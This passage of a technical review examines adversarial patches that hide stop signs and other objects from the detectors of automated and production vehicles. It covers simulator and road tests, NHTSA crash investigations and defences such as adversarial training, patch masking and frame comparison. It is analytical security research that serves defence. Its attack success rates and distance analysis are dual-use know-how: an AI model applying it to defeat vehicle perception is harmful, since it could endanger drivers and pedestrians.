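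Part of the difference comes from the detectors. YOLOv5 missed most unpatched signs beyond 35 metres, so a high miss rate at that distance is weak evidence that the patch worked. Compared with unpatched signs, the original FTE patch raised the miss rate most between 25 and 35 metres, by 41 to 48 percentage points. Between 35 and 40 metres it raised the rate by only 25 points.

Image resolution also matters. *AdROD* attributes the patch's failure beyond 12 metres to the camera, which couldn't capture enough of the pattern. At 20 metres, a 30-inch-wide stop sign is about 63 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a lens with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, and 21 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide image. A distance in metres therefore has to be converted to pixels before it can be applied to another camera. *AdROD* also reports a separate test with a wide-angle vehicle camera, in which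 the sign looked smaller. New patches made for that test at two resolutions fooled the undefended detector in 72% and 76% of frames.

The distances an attacker optimises for also affect the trend. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of RP2 in simulation, one optimised for a narrow range of small, distant signs and the other for signs of almost any size. At 4 to 5 metres, the narrow version succeeded in 7% of frames and the broad version in 99%. At 10 to 15 metres, the rates were 68% and 0%. The broad version worked very close up and far away but failed in between, including at distances that matter for a car at 25 mph. *AdROD* similarly attributes its patch's weaker results within 4 metres to the rarity of such close views during optimisation.

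A patch that works only at long range delays the first detection. It causes a violation if the delay lasts beyond the braking point, so it is more dangerous to a fast car, which must brake farther from the sign. A patch that works only at short range cannot prevent the first detection, but it may make the system lose a sign it has already found. At 20 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car covers the four metres in which the outdoor *AdROD* patch always worked in about 14 frames, enough to delete a track under Apollo's six-miss rule. At 35 mph, it covers them in only five. A planner that keeps the stop point until the car has passed it would be safe in both cases.

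*AdROD* also includes a closed-loop test in CARLA, in which the car begins its stopping procedure after three detections within a short window, two of them in consecutive frames. Without a patch, the car always stopped before the line at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With a SysAdv patch and no defence, its performance fell rapidly as speed rose. At 40 km/h, it still missed more than 10% of stops when the patch was weakened by fully matching its brightness to the surroundings. Running the detector less often, down to five times a second, made less difference than driving faster.

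The outdoor footage doesn't explain these missed stops. If the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the sign, a car at 40 km/h would get about 14 frames to confirm the sign, and braking at 6 m/s², it would need only about 10 metres to stop. Either the patch worked from further away in the simulator, or the simulated car couldn't detect the sign until it was close.

### A sign detected too late

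A lower confidence score can cause a failure even if the car eventually detects the sign. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) tested five patterns on the surface of a stop sign in CARLA. They drew the patterns in an image editor, using ideas from earlier papers, and didn't optimise them against the car's detector. The detection score for an unaltered sign was 75%. All five patterns lowered it, and the team used the one that lowered it most.

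The car approached at 85 km/h and braked with constant force once the detector's score for the sign passed a threshold. It stopped about 4 metres before the ordinary sign and about 10 metres past the altered one, a difference of 14.6 metres. Because the braking force was constant, the car must have started braking 14.6 metres later, a delay of about 0.6 seconds at that speed. The altered sign's score still passed the threshold, but only once the car was closer and the sign looked bigger.

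This result depends crucially on the car's speed. At 85 km/h (53 mph), a car needs at least 28 metres to stop, even if it decelerates at 9.81 m/s², the reference maximum in the team's braking formula. Since the car stopped 10 metres past the altered sign, it must have detected the sign from at least 18 metres away. At the same deceleration, a car travelling at 35 mph would stop in 12.5 metres, so it would have stopped before the sign if detection distance doesn't depend on speed. Weaker braking wouldn't change this conclusion, because it would mean the car had detected the sign from even further away.

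Romano Martinez and colleagues tested two remedies. The first calculated the braking force from the car's speed and its distance to the sign, and the car stopped 7 metres before the altered sign. The second applied full braking when a side camera detected the sign, and the car stopped 3 metres before it. The first remedy worked without improving the detector, which suggests that constant braking was a large part of the original failure. A controller that brakes equally hard at 25 metres and at 40 can't make up for a late detection, even when harder braking would stop the car in time.

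With both remedies on, the team repeated the test at five sign positions. The car began braking 33 to 39 metres from an ordinary sign and 26 to 38 metres from an altered one. At four positions, the altered sign delayed braking by 1 to 10 metres. At the fifth, the car began braking nearly 2 metres earlier for the altered sign, so the pattern did not cause all of the variation.

### Covering the sign on a small vehicle

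*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) reports stop-sign trials on a QCar 2, a small research vehicle from the same family as the one in D'Urso and colleagues' confidence tests. This time the vehicle drove itself around an indoor track. It braked after accumulating enough detections and estimating the distance to the sign, so the detector's output directly affected its braking.

The outcome depended largely on how much of the sign the patch covered. With 30% or 60% covered, confidence fell, but the detector still found the sign occasionally, which was enough to trigger braking, and the vehicle stopped properly every time. With 90% or 100% covered, the vehicle always failed to brake or braked too late.

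The first half of this result is direct evidence that a confidence drop need not cause a missed stop. The second half is weak evidence about adversarial patterns, because a patch that covers 90% or more of a sign hides the lettering and most of the shape and colour, so a blank sheet might work just as well. Tsai and colleagues don't report an occlusion baseline, so the pattern's contribution is unknown.

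With near-total cover, the team also varied how long the attack lasted:

| Duration of attack | Frames without a detection | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 second | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 48–58 | 100% |

The team started each attack only after the detector had reliably found the sign, and timed it to coincide with braking. The paper calls the patch physical, but a printed sheet stuck to a sign can't appear on cue and vanish half a second later. These trials therefore resemble a temporary detector outage more than a patched sign on the street.

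The timing also means the vehicle had already detected the sign before every failure. With spatial memorisation, it could have stopped anyway. The 40-frame tracker in Wang and colleagues' study would have kept track of the sign through the half-second and one-second gaps. A full-size car at 35 mph travels about 8 metres in half a second, so a system that drops a confirmed sign that quickly would be fragile even without an attacker, because a passing lorry could hide the sign for as long.

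Tsai and colleagues' defence fills such gaps for a short time. It compares the distance from the vehicle's depth camera with the distance from its lidar. When the two disagree, it replaces the camera's figure with a corrected one, based on a model that forecasts from recent measurements. In the main trials, with attacks lasting between 0.5 and 3 seconds, the results were:

| Condition | Proper stops | Average braking delay in proper stops |
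|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack, no defence | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack with defence | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The improvement from 5 stops to 24 is too large to be chance. However, the paper describes ten trials per condition with two stops in each, which would make 20 stops instead of 30. The delay figures also cover only successful stops.

Most of the remaining failures came from the three-second attacks, which lasted longer than the correction could compensate for. In the team's offline tests, the forecasts extended only about 0.32 seconds ahead. The defence also ran on a separate computer that communicated with the vehicle over a network, with an average cycle of 49 milliseconds. The team notes that this setup may have shortened the time available for a correction.

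### Driving systems without a separate detector

In all these tests, the system had to decide whether it had detected a stop sign. Some newer systems don't make this decision. Instead, a neural network takes in camera images, often with a navigation command or the next GPS point on the route, and predicts waypoints, a short series of positions that the vehicle should pass through. A controller then uses the direction of the waypoints to set the steering and their spacing to set the speed through throttle and braking. Other networks predict steering, throttle and braking directly.

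A network that predicts the vehicle's path and speed directly has no detection threshold, but a patch can shift those predictions by any amount. Whether the shift matters depends on the controller and on any rules that can override the network. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing the predicted waypoints, the commands and the vehicle's movement with and without the patch.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) made these comparisons on three complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. NEAT predicts waypoints, Rails predicts commands, and TCP predicts both. The team placed patches in the simulated scene without changing the systems' code. They knew the networks' parameters but assumed no access to the controllers or rules.

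The team first tried to make the vehicles stop unnecessarily. A patch on the road stopped all three systems. For TCP, they repeated the test three times with the same result. Neither random noise nor a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting stopped the TCP vehicle. However, they had turned off realistic lighting on the patch itself, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors.

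Steering attacks were much less successful. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left, but the vehicle kept to its lane. Both TCP and NEAT ignore waypoints that point too far from the next GPS point on the route and steer towards the GPS point instead. Even when the team replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the vehicle stayed in its lane. TCP left its lane only after the team switched off this rule. The patch failed on NEAT even with the rule off, probably because the controller smoothed out the change.

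These rules do part of what a tracker does in a modular system by stopping some of the network's errors from reaching the wheels. The protection depends on the system, the error and the location. The GPS rule checks the vehicle's direction, so an unnecessary stop doesn't trigger it. Wong and colleagues estimate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in one CARLA town. Still, *Beyond Crash* reports a high success rate in diverting TCP, using patterns that changed in response to the victim's driving.

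Neither study tried to hide a stop sign from a system without a detector. A researcher could test this by recording the speed at which the system plans to reach the stop line, first with an ordinary sign, then with a plain patch on the sign, and then with an optimised patch. The ordinary sign would have to come first, because without reliable stops for it there would be no baseline for measuring the patch's effect.

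## Tests and crash records of production vehicles

Production cars run closed software, so researchers usually have to test them by driving past a sign and recording what the car reports. Few teams have done this with adversarial signs. Official crash records cover millions of vehicles, but most of the failures they describe did not involve an attacker.

### A test track in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, drove a production car past printed speed-limit signs on a test track in the Negev desert. Their patterns could cover the whole face of a sign and were designed to make the car read one speed limit as another. The team drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign-recognition system's output from the car's internal network.

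About 40% of the printed signs worked, and the ones that worked did so on almost every lap. The team had selected the printed signs from about 1,500 generated designs. It showed the designs on a television screen, kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the usable viewing positions, and chose by hand which of those to print. The 40% success rate therefore applies only to designs that had already transferred to one unfamiliar model.

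Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failed attack if the car didn't react to it, reasoning that ignoring an adversarial sign is a valid response. For a stop sign, no reaction is the dangerous outcome, so the 40% success rate leaves out the result closest to a hiding attack. The rate includes some signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the team couldn't find the cause. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in that time and might miss every sign along the way.

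### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and presented the study at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not identify the cars, but they listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Of the four cars, which the paper calls C1 to C4, C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed-limit signs.

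The researchers rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks whose creators had shown that a hiding attack could transfer between models in the physical world. They optimised each attack separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Three attacks, two source models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. Neither source model came from the cars, so every test was a transfer attack.

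The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres, three times for each combination. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign before the car passed it. For speed limit signs, the researchers checked the display as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only when they reach the sign. The signs were temporary and weren't on any map, so stored map data can't explain the failed attacks.

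All four cars recognised every unpatched sign. RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers.

The original papers counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the commercial study counted whole approaches, so the two percentages measure different things. The commercial study's 6.7% also includes 18 combinations with speed-limit signs, none of which worked. For stop signs alone, the rate was 2 in 12, or 17%, and for C2's stop-sign function it was 2 in 6.

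The originally published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars, while RP2, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, was one of the two attacks that fooled C2.

Three runs are too few to show that a combination never works. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 63% after zero successes in three runs, and as low as 37% after three successes. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because there was no variation between repeats. That is plausible for runs made minutes apart with the same print in the same light, but the lack of variation is little evidence of what would happen on another day. The team avoided longer sessions because the light would have changed.

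The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because the system had about seven times as long to find it at 5 mph as it would at 35 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but about 3 seconds at 35 mph. Two attacks fooled C2 despite this, and some of the 28 failures might have been successes at normal speed.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four. A brand may use different cameras and software in different models, so 33.2% is hard to justify as a minimum.

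The study also did not test braking. In a car that brakes for signs automatically, the display and the planner may use the detector's output differently.

### Signs that stay in memory

After noticing that C2 kept showing a stop sign until the car had passed it, the researchers tested how long the cars store a sign. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. At that point, a stored speed limit would appear on the dashboard, and the symbol for a stored stop sign would disappear.

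C2, C3 and C4 still retained the sign after 60 seconds, even when they had detected it for only one second. A tracker that deletes an unmatched object after two or three seconds could not do this. C1 had not retained the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest gap tested, though it may have an ordinary tracker that retains objects for less time.

| Car and sign | Remembered the sign after 60 seconds | Successful attack combinations |
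|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason the attacks did so badly. The table gives this idea little support, because C1 resisted every patch without long-term memory, and the only car that any patch fooled had long-term memory. The patches may have failed to transfer to most of the cars' detectors, in which case memory made no difference. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because a dashboard symbol doesn't show how many frames the detector missed.

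C2's memory makes its result more serious, because the patches must have kept the car from storing the sign at any point during a slow approach.

### Why hiding has to work every time

Suppose a car can detect an unpatched sign from distance $d$ and must see it for time $t$ before storing it. At speed $v$, the car travels $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches in which it could store the sign. Let $f_j$ be the chance that an attack succeeds in stretch $j$.

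Because the car needs to store a sign only once, a hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch and an appearing attack in only one. If the stretches are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch of an approach, while an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one. With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches and an appearing attack on 97%. If both attacks have the same success rates in each stretch, the appearing attack never does worse overall.

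A hiding attack and an appearing attack can have the same average success rate but opposite outcomes. If each always works in the far half of an approach and never in the near half, both average 50%, but the hiding attack would always fail and the appearing attack would always succeed.

Researchers usually measure miss rates over fixed distances, such as five metres, which don't match the stretches in the formula. The team therefore adjusts for the difference. With $n$ measured segments, the hiding formula becomes

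$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The team filmed printed stop signs outdoors from 30 metres inward and applied the formula at 25, 30 and 35 mph. It didn't know $t$, so it averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer results in this table are averages over six detectors that the attacks had not used:

| Attack | Frames missed, known detector | Revised success rate | Frames missed, six unseen detectors | Revised success rate |
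|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 has a low revised rate because the detector missed the sign in only 10% of frames taken 5 to 10 metres away, though it missed the sign in almost all frames taken from beyond 20 metres.

Oddly, RP2 and FTE have higher revised rates against unseen detectors than against the ones they were optimised on. Applying the formula to RP2's average miss rates on the six unseen detectors would give about 6%, not 14.5%. The gap probably arises because some detectors miss the sign at nearly every distance while others are hardly affected. This would resemble the result on real cars, where only one model was vulnerable.

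The revised rates also reverse which of SIB's two attacks is more successful. On the known detector, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Against unseen detectors, the rates are 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

The average frame-level success rate can also make improvements to an appearing attack look more valuable than they are. SIB combines a short-range and a long-range pattern in one sign. Wang and colleagues added this feature to RP2's appearing attack, which raised its average frame-level success rate by 22%. The revised rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version almost always succeeded at least once.

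These revised rates are estimates for detectors with an assumed memory, not measurements of commercial cars, and they depend heavily on $t$. For RP2 at 35 mph, the formula gives about 20% if the car needs a second to store a sign, and 0.2% if it needs a quarter of a second. The formula also treats the share of frames missed in a stretch as the chance that the car fails to store the sign there, but that chance depends on how many good frames the car needs. If a detector misses 60% of frames, a car that needs one good frame will almost certainly store the sign, while one that needs ten in a row almost certainly won't.

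SysHA also counts an attack as failed when the car detects the sign too late to stop. At 30 mph, hard braking takes about 15 metres. In the team's footage, YOLOv3 missed the SIB sign in 99.2% of frames between 20 and 15 metres, and in every frame from 30 to 20 metres. A car with that detector would almost never find the sign in time to stop. SIB's revised success rate is still only 45.1%, because the detector often found the sign at closer range, when the car could display a symbol on the dashboard but could not avoid the violation. In the footage behind the same group's simulator tests, the miss rate between 20 and 15 metres was only 9.6%, so the outcome depends heavily on the particular print.

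To predict missed stops, the product should include only the stretches within the critical range, which could make it much higher than the published value. This cutoff doesn't apply to an appearing attack, because a false stop sign can make the car brake whenever the system detects it.

### Stopped vehicles that cars hit without an attacker

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that April. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor BlueCruise braked before the impact in either crash, according to Automotive Dive. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the federal accident investigator, the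 NTSB, places the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

NHTSA later upgraded its investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this means the agency has found enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA's June 2025 letter to Ford, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, listed four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones.

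BlueCruise uses radar as well as cameras, so reliance on a single kind of sensor did not cause these crashes. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that above 62 mph the system's cruise control stops responding to stationary objects, to prevent unnecessary braking for bridges and roadside signs. IoT World Today quotes NHTSA documents on the "potential for false detection of stationary objects at long distances" above that speed.

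Ford's designers had to balance false alarms against missed objects, as engineers do when they set a detection threshold, but they used a speed cutoff instead. Above 62 mph, the cruise control won't brake for a parked car, however high the car's confidence score. Only other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, can respond above that speed, so a patch that lowered the score would matter only if it also affected those systems.

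Higher speed also leaves less room for a late detection. At 70 mph, a car needs about 82 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², and 144 metres at 3.4 m/s². If a detector first finds a stopped car at 80 metres, as in the earlier calculations, even braking at 6 m/s² can't prevent the collision.

Ford blames most of the incidents on inattention or misuse and says its safeguards worked as designed. According to The Wall Street Journal, NHTSA has said that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at night and at highway speeds appeared to be a factor in the collisions. Both explanations can be true, because a supervised system relies on the driver to notice what it misses.

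NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility is more relevant to patches. FSD relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents, including one in which a car killed a pedestrian. The agency found that in some crashes FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path."

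A patch could cause either failure. But glare, fog and dust affect much of the image, so a system can check whether the camera's view is degraded. FSD had such a check, but it failed to warn the driver in time in these crashes. According to Jalopnik, Tesla's improved version would have affected only three of the nine incidents. A patch would be harder to detect with this kind of check because it changes one object and leaves the rest of the image clear.

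### Red lights, stop signs and school buses

NHTSA began a separate investigation of FSD's traffic violations in October 2025. Its opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit other vehicles.

Not all of these red-light violations look like missed detections. According to a summary published by the Center for Auto Safety, some of the cars had stopped completely before entering the junction. A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it has probably detected the light at some point. The error may have come later, for example if the system lost the light, misread its colour or matched the wrong signal to its lane. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. Some of the 19 reports of red-light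 violations described by InsideEVs involved FSD failing to detect or display the signal's state correctly.

NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess how well FSD both detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, of the kind a successful hiding attack could cause. Tesla's data confirmed that the Model 3's driver-assistance system was on, but that doesn't establish whether the car detected the sign. The detector could have missed it, the planner could have failed to act on it, or the driver could have pressed the accelerator.

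Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver in an unrelated Texas crash overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A record that links a crash to driver assistance therefore does not by itself show that the perception system failed.

In 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). Waymo issued a voluntary software recall that December, and the NTSB later opened an investigation. A car that drives around a bus has probably detected it, so these incidents look more like failures to follow the rule than failures to detect the bus.

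In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

These are the main cases, with vehicle counts for BlueCruise from EVMagz and for FSD's visibility problems from Jalopnik:

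| System and problem | Vehicles covered | Reported incidents | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, stationary vehicles | 129,222 | 4 frontal collisions | Engineering analysis |
| FSD, poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 | Engineering analysis |
| FSD, traffic violations | 2,882,566 | 58 | Preliminary evaluation |
| Tesla robotaxis, school-zone speeds | About 1,000 | 4 | Petition under review |
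| Waymo, stopped school buses | Not given | About 20 | Voluntary recall |

### What crash records leave out

These numbers can't be used to calculate failure rates. The vehicle counts show how many cars have a system, not how far they drove with it on or how many stopped vehicles and red lights they handled correctly. Crash reports also leave out most cases in which a driver noticed the error and braked.

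Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automated driving technology may have been on, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. The company also says that about three dozen of some 2,000 driver reports to NHTSA involved crashes, including nine with the hands-free mode on. These counts come from different sources and cover different features, so they can't be added together.

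Tesla's crash records are also incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into the company's late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem and said it had fixed it. The agency also believes that Tesla may have underreported crashes in poor visibility because of limits in its internal data and labelling. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe redactions in federal records that limit what the public can learn about the causes.

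None of the NHTSA investigations described here began with a suspected patch. They show that production systems can fail to respond to stopped vehicles and traffic controls even without one. They don't show how often a patch would cause the same failure, or whether someone has already used one successfully. If a patch hid a stop sign from the system and the driver also missed it, the crash report might record only that the driver ran the sign while driver assistance was on.

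To attribute a crash at a stop sign to an adversarial patch, an investigator would first have to notice the pattern and preserve it. They would then need the car's camera images and the software version it was running, and would have to repeat the car's approach to the sign with the adversarial patch, with a plain patch and with no patch.

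## Defences and run-time checks

Engineers can defend a detector against patches by training it on patched images, covering the patch before detection, or by checking the result against earlier frames, other detectors, a map or other sensors. A defence may lower accuracy on ordinary images, or take so long that the car has left the critical range before the result is ready.

Test results also depend on what the attacker knows. A defence may stop a patch optimised on an undefended detector but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the patch against the detector and the defence together.

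*AdROD* compared several defences on the same images, with patches added digitally to 256 photographs of stop signs and 218 images of cars. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or placed the box badly. None of the attacks in this table was adaptive, because the team optimised every patch on the undefended detector, a small YOLO model:

| Defence | SysAdv patch on stop signs | Smooth SysAdv patch on stop signs | Patch on cars | Clean mAP | Relative time per image |
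|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 38% | 91% | 56.2 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19% | 9% | 61% | 53.9 | 1 |
| LGS, which smooths busy areas | 52% | 41% | 65% | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| SAC, which finds and removes patches | 73% | 38% | 64% | 55.8 | 5.6 |
| AdROD-I, which uses ten random detectors | 20% | 15% | 25% | 54.1 | 13.1 |

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers add patches to the training images, keep the correct labels, and adjust the detector until it finds the objects anyway. In its full form, the training solves

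$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\; L\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $A$ puts patch $p$ on image $x$, $y$ holds the correct labels, and $L$ is the error of a detector $f$ with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximum is the worst patch for the current detector, and the outer minimum is the detector that copes best with such patches.

Finding a new most damaging patch at every training step is slow. *PBCAT* (2025) updates the patch and the detector from a single calculation, which brings the computation needed close to that of ordinary training. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) instead uses ready-made patches, placing each at a random position inside an object's box with a probability of 25%.

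The finished detector runs as fast as before, but it usually loses some accuracy on clean images. The loss was 2.3 points of mAP in the *AdROD* comparison. *IPG* (2025) kept half of the training images free of patches to prevent this, but clean accuracy still fell.

The protection is also narrow. Training on patched stop signs cut the success rate of SysAdv on stop signs from 73% to 19%, but a patch on a car still succeeded 61% of the time. The success rate of a square patch on people rose from 59% to 65%. The 19% was also measured with an attacker who didn't optimise a new patch against the trained network. Since the network doesn't change after release, an attacker who obtains a copy can do so.

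### Finding and masking the patch

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding patches without training on examples of them. It assumes that a patch is largely unrelated to its surroundings and that its image quality differs from that of the rest of the image. For each small window of the image, PAD measures how much information the window shares with its neighbours. It also recompresses the image at different quality settings and looks for areas that change differently from the rest. It combines the two resulting maps, discards the lowest 80% of values, removes isolated specks, and matches what remains to outlines from a general-purpose segmentation model. If the suspicious area fills more than half of an outlined region, PAD paints the region black.

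On photographs of people, PAD raised the mAP of YOLOv5s from 28% to 84% against one patch, but only from 36% to 42% against the natural-looking patch that it handled worst. The tests used existing patches that had not been adapted to PAD. On clean images, mAP changed by less than half a percentage point for each of three detectors.

NAPGuard takes the more direct route of training a detector to recognise patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared it with ten other defences, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table gives average precision for people wearing patches:

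| Defence | Mean | Worst result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | not given | not applicable |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |

A car at 35 mph travels half a kilometre while PAD processes one image. NAPGuard would also be too slow at the benchmark's speed. If it processed images one after another, a car that could first detect a stop sign at 45 metres would get only three useful frames, even with hard braking, but Apollo's tracker needs four detections to open a track. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like ordinary images, is fast enough to be practical.

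NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet protected the detector better. A high patch-detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence helps the detector find the hidden object. NAPGuard also depends on its training examples. With NAPGuard, average precision was 84% against one familiar type of patch and about 50% against two types it had not trained on. Retraining it on a more varied collection raised the two lower figures to 71% and 73%.

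These results may not carry over to road signs. SAC doubled average precision in tests on people, but in the *AdROD* comparison, success rates on stop signs were identical to three decimal places with and without it. *AdROD* attributes this to patches that look more realistic and have less regular shapes than the square, noisy ones SAC was built for. Image size also matters. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that images in a standard collection of pictures of people average about 630 by 650 pixels, while those in seven driving collections average between about 1,230 and 1,920 pixels wide and usually show people much smaller.

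Masking also can't restore the part of the sign under the patch, so at best it turns an optimised patch into a plain one. Judging by the black squares in the QCar tests, perfect masking of a large patch would have raised the sign's score by only about 0.1 at 0.30 metres and lowered it at 0.60 metres.

The defence could also mask the sign itself, because a stop sign, like a patch, is a printed object made separately from its surroundings. When Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 540 frames of people with printed patches, PAD similarly often mistook the person for a patch. The defences also did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch, which is roughly the view a driver has of a stop sign.

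Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC and LGS. An attacker can evade LGS by making the patch smoother, but this also makes the patch less effective. In the *AdROD* comparison, LGS didn't stop the smooth patch, but that patch succeeded only 38% of the time on an undefended detector, about half as often as the ordinary version. PAD resisted the adaptive attacks well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising a patch through its complex segmentation model. That difficulty makes a successful patch harder to find by the usual methods, but one could still exist.

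### Comparing the output with an earlier frame

Most of these methods process each image separately, although a car's camera supplies continuous video. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) introduces ADAV, which compares the detector's raw output with its output half a second earlier. YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes per frame, and ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between the two outputs. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when a patch had appeared between the first frame and the second.

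If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV finds the pixels that contributed most to it, masks them and runs the detector again. It then stores the cleaned output as a reference for later frames.

On driving videos with digitally added patches, ADAV raised mAP from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the loss caused by the patches. On clean video, it lowered mAP from 0.46 to 0.44. The system ran at 56 frames a second on clean video and 20 under attack, compared with 63 for the detector alone.

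With large patches, the first stage caught 95% of patched frames, and 83% of its alarms were correct. Together with the reported 88% accuracy, these figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of clean frames. If both sets of differences were normally distributed, a threshold that caught 95% of patched frames would flag only 1.4% of clean ones. Either real video contains many more abrupt changes than a normal distribution would predict, or the tuned threshold was much lower. With small patches, the first stage caught only 52% of patched frames.

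Mu accepts false alarms because the second stage may find nothing suspicious and leave the image unchanged. Tolerating them is reasonable when an alarm triggers more computation, but such alarms would be a poor basis for braking.

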